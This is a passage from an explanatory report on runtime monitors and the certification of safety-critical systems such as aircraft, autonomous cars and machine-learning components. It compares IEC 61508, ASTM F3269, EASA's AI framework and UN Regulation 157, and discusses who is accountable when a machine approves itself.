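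A diagnosis only needs to be precise enough to choose a response. In Rushby's example of a jet engine, there are only four options: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher. If two possible faults call for the same action, there is no need to find out in flight which one occurred.

| Limit | What no engineering can remove | What better engineering can change | Most useful remedies |
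|---|---|---|---|
| Unobservable conditions | Identical readings from different situations | Which readings the system takes and remembers | Diverse sensors, system-level diagnosis |
| Unstated assumptions | Doubt about whether the list is complete | How many assumptions people find | Human review of anomalies |
| Shared causes | Errors common to both sides of a comparison | How much the two sides share | Diverse sensors |
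| Mismatched models | The time needed to contradict a small probability | Broken links and outdated values | Human review of fleet data, wider margins |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The lack of a detector for every kind of novelty | How far apart familiar and unfamiliar readings are | Diverse sensors, human review of anomalies |
| Late detection | Dangers that give too little warning | Delays in recognition and response | Wider margins |
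| Harmful responses | Choices between situations that look the same | Whether the response suits both possibilities | System-level diagnosis, milder responses |

People who review logged anomalies can question the assumptions a program works from, which the program cannot do, but they have to notice that an entry matters. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, explain that the 777's redundancy hid the 2001 failure from the pilots. Maintenance staff could read a message on the ground, but it meant only that the unit had lost a spare part. Boeing advised airlines that replacing the unit at that stage was an economic decision, not a safety one.

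Information also has to reach the right people. After the San Francisco collision, the full video became available at 2:14 in the morning, but staff received no notification until 6:28, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. One remote operator had seen and heard the bumps, but Cruise did not interview the remote team until 10 and 12 October. The collision was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving by the company's vehicles, so earlier logs contained no similar case.

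Even a successful review takes time to change a fleet. Twenty-eight days after the upset, the FAA ordered 777 operators to install an older version of the software, in which other functions suppressed the error. Cruise took 31 days after the collision to announce a recall of 950 vehicles.

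## What do certification authorities accept today?

As of late 2026, authorities accept runtime monitors as part of a design that they approve before use, and they use evidence from operation to decide whether to continue an approval. They do not let a machine approve itself. The credit a developer gets for a monitor varies a good deal between industries, and some of the most relevant rules are still drafts.

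### Reconfiguration is "not recommended"

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. For a function that acts only when needed, SIL 2 requires a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

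The IEC (1997) draft of the software part of the standard rates software design techniques, including "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system moves its functions to the parts that still work after a failure. The draft neither recommends nor discourages this technique at SIL 1, but marks it "NR", meaning "positively not recommended", at SILs 2 to 4. A developer may still use it at those levels if the safety plan explains why and the assessor agrees. The draft gives the same ratings to using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

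At SILs 2 to 4, the same table recommends a "safety bag", an external monitor that stops the main computer from doing anything unsafe. It is one of eight alternative ways of tolerating faults, and a developer needs only one. The committee accepted a checker with fixed rules nearly thirty years ago, while discouraging systems that rearrange themselves. This distinction is reasonable because an assessor can examine a fixed rule in advance.

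These ratings come from a draft of the first edition, so a developer today has to consult the 2010 edition, which is in force. Voting on the general part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026), and the software part had reached the IEC's final-text stage in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

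The new edition will probably keep the old approach. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the software part, keeps the guide to selecting techniques as a binding annex. A draft scope from the British standards body BSI covers AI by dividing software into classes. Roughly, existing safety methods are enough for class I, while class II needs additional ones. The standard would apply to class II only together with a separate technical specification.

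### Monitoring in place of design evidence

Aviation has a standard, F3269, that goes considerably further. ASTM International, a private standards organisation, first published it for uncrewed aircraft as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for a complex function. A developer could, for example, use car-industry software with a long service history but no aviation paperwork, or a component whose source code is unavailable.

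The design resembles Simplex. Four trusted parts surround the complex function:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency
- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour
- one or more recovery functions, which keep the aircraft safe
- a switch, which puts a recovery function in control

The complex function may be a neural network. The 2021 edition also allows for designs in which a human acts as the complex function or the recovery function.

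*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the revision. The group includes the chair of the committee that wrote the revision and an FAA software specialist. They write that the trusted parts must have the same assurance level as the function they guard. If the complex function would have needed level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need it too. The developer therefore still produces level A evidence, but for a few small programs instead of one large one.

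The engineers also have to establish "coverage", which means that at every point in the complex function's intended range, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a drone's learned autopilot is meant to fly in winds of up to 15 m/s. The monitor works throughout that range, but the recovery function can control the drone only in winds of up to 10 m/s. The engineers must either improve the recovery function or forbid the use of the autopilot in winds above 10 m/s.

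Unusually, the 2021 edition lets developers upgrade the complex function after initial certification with minimal changes to the approval, because the approval rests mainly on the trusted parts. Otherwise, a company that retrained its autopilot every month could face twelve certifications a year. But an upgrade can invalidate the work done on the trusted parts. If the new autopilot can command sharper turns than the old one, the monitor's safety margin may be too small, and someone has to catch this before the upgrade goes into service.

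A developer can propose F3269 as a method to an authority, which then decides whether to accept it for a particular aircraft. ASTM "anticipated" that the practice would help authorities accept functions that had been difficult to certify, but that expectation does not establish how many authorities have granted approvals on this basis.

### European rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for learned components. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA hopes to extend the framework to more areas of aviation.

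EASA's first proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that collaborate with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency was moving towards such area-specific requirements. Developers can therefore see what kind of evidence EASA is likely to want, but the framework is still changing.

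In a 2026 discussion paper for other aviation authorities, EASA lists the evidence needed to show that a learned system works safely within its declared operational domain. The list includes requirements, verification, robustness tests, configuration control and performance monitoring. EASA therefore treats monitoring as one kind of evidence among several, whereas F3269 lets it replace much of the evidence about the complex function. Monitoring and configuration control can also help keep an approval valid by revealing that performance has declined or that an aircraft is running an unapproved version.

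In its machine-learning guidance, EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. It also expects developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the component's domain and to tell users when inputs fall outside it.

The two domains can be hard to connect. An airline might describe the conditions as "clear daylight", but a camera monitor needs limits on quantities such as brightness and contrast. An image taken at dusk over a brightly lit airport can satisfy those limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned component. This matters for runtime checks because a monitor protects the safety case only if its limits correspond to the case's assumptions.

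EASA has also studied the subject with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Their report, *CoDANN II*, analyzes a system that spots other air traffic by camera, and covers runtime monitoring and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

Until general rules exist, an authority can write a "special condition", an extra set of requirements for a feature that the existing rules do not cover well. The British Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) wrote *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* because the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. The special condition refers to EASA's framework, which includes separate guidance on mitigating the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain a learned model. A runtime monitor is a natural way to mitigate that risk.

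### Cars that know when to hand over

For road vehicles, one recognised check is whether the car is about to leave its operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways. The system must check itself for failures and recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver, such as the approaching end of the motorway. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means stopping.

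Germany's vehicle authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under this regulation in December 2021. Because the system checks its operating conditions, the manufacturer can limit its safety claim to those conditions. The manufacturer does not have to show that the system can drive safely through a town, because the car is supposed to hand control back to the driver before it gets there. But the claim depends on the car detecting the limit of those conditions early enough for the driver to respond.

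A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so it depends more heavily on its own assessment. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the taxi company Zoox uses a "robot monitor" to assess the health of the whole vehicle, across hardware and software, and that Waymo applies similar principles. These examples show that companies use self-monitoring, but they do not establish how much weight any authority gave to the monitors.

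An authority would struggle to judge some of these measurements. Schubert and colleagues point out that a car cannot directly measure how often it misses pedestrians. Engineers have to use substitutes, such as the detector's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. To give credit for such a monitor, the authority needs evidence that the substitutes track the true miss rate closely enough.

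### What credit have monitors earned?

Approved systems already contain runtime checks, but their safety cases vary widely in how much they rely on these checks. Regulators probably gave little or no credit to the comparison between the Boeing 777's main and backup data units when they approved the aircraft, because Boeing's analysis had made that check seem unnecessary.

At Sizewell B, a second, hard-wired safety system had a larger role in the argument. The limit for the software-based shutdown system was ten times looser than the typical target for primary protection. The hard-wired system provides separate protection and does not monitor the software, but the case shows that regulators will accept a weaker claim for a complex part if a simple one backs it up.

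The rules themselves compare as follows:

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Use of runtime checks |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition in force, third edition not yet published | Approval before use, with an external monitor as one option in the 1997 draft |
| ASTM F3269 | Current edition active since November 2021 | Approval before use, with monitoring in place of some design evidence |
| EASA's AI framework | General specifications proposed in November 2025, rules for particular areas in preparation | Approval before use, and monitoring that can help keep the approval valid |
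| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since January 2021 | Approval before use, with a check for leaving the operating conditions |

Under all four, people outside the machine decide whether to approve it.

### Who answers for an automatic approval?

Researchers disagree about whether this should change. On one view, certification is ultimately a human judgement, as Rushby also said when he proposed runtime certification. Whoever accepts a risk does so on behalf of the people exposed to it, and must be able to defend the decision to an inquiry or a court. A program can record its calculation, but it cannot be held accountable for accepting the risk.

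The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, has raised a related concern about EASA's proposal. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as opposing "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, and as saying that calling a system "AI" does not justify a lower level of control. The objection is about learned components, but it applies at least as strongly to an approval that a machine issues for reasons nobody can follow.

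*Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) argues that open and adaptive systems can take on a potentially infinite number of configurations, so software has to assess new ones automatically during operation. If a person had to approve each configuration, many of these systems could not work together.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority decide what probability of failure is acceptable and over what range of inputs, a decision that has consequences for civil liability. Statistical tools then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with the authority's limit. The proposal concerns tests before use, but people could also set the limits for checks in operation and leave the calculation to the machine.

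The technical part also involves judgement. The tools rely on certain confidence scores from the network following a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this does not hold for every application, so somebody has to decide whether the method is suitable. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. It requires about 1.5 million randomly chosen inputs for a margin of error of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and a hundred times as many for a margin ten times smaller.

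An automated system is easier to defend when it can choose only from options that people have already accepted. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) sets out what the safety case for one such system must show. Before use, engineers argue that the system will carry out only the accepted options, that each option is safe under stated assumptions, and that the system switches between them safely. When the system selects an option during operation, it adds that option's restrictions to its safety case, which must also show that the environment satisfies them.

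For example, a drone with three height sensors might be allowed to continue on two if the wind is below 8 m/s. When a sensor fails, the drone adds the wind limit to its safety case and measures the wind. People have already decided that two sensors are enough below that limit, so the drone only has to establish a fact. Suppose instead that it loses two sensors and composes a new argument for continuing with the last one and a map. Somebody has to judge whether that argument is convincing, and no person has done so.

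The human-judgement view is therefore a much stronger objection to the second drone than to the first. People have already made the judgements the first drone relies on, so requiring a new human decision would only add delay. The second drone's program would decide what counts as adequate evidence, which is the part of certification that authorities have kept for themselves.

Even a simple check can leave responsibility unclear when several companies contribute to it. Suppose a tractor and a baler exchange certificates, the check passes, and the combination injures someone. The tractor's maker wrote the guarantees, the baler's maker wrote the demands, an industry committee defined the terms, and the farmer started the machines. Each may have done their part correctly. An expert or authorised body reviews each machine's conditional safety certificate by hand before issuing it, but nobody reviews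 the particular pair of machines.

The industry could settle this in advance by making one party responsible for the combination, such as the manufacturer of the machine that leads the collaboration. The machines would also need to record each check, including the values used, so that investigators could find out which assumption was false and who was responsible for it.
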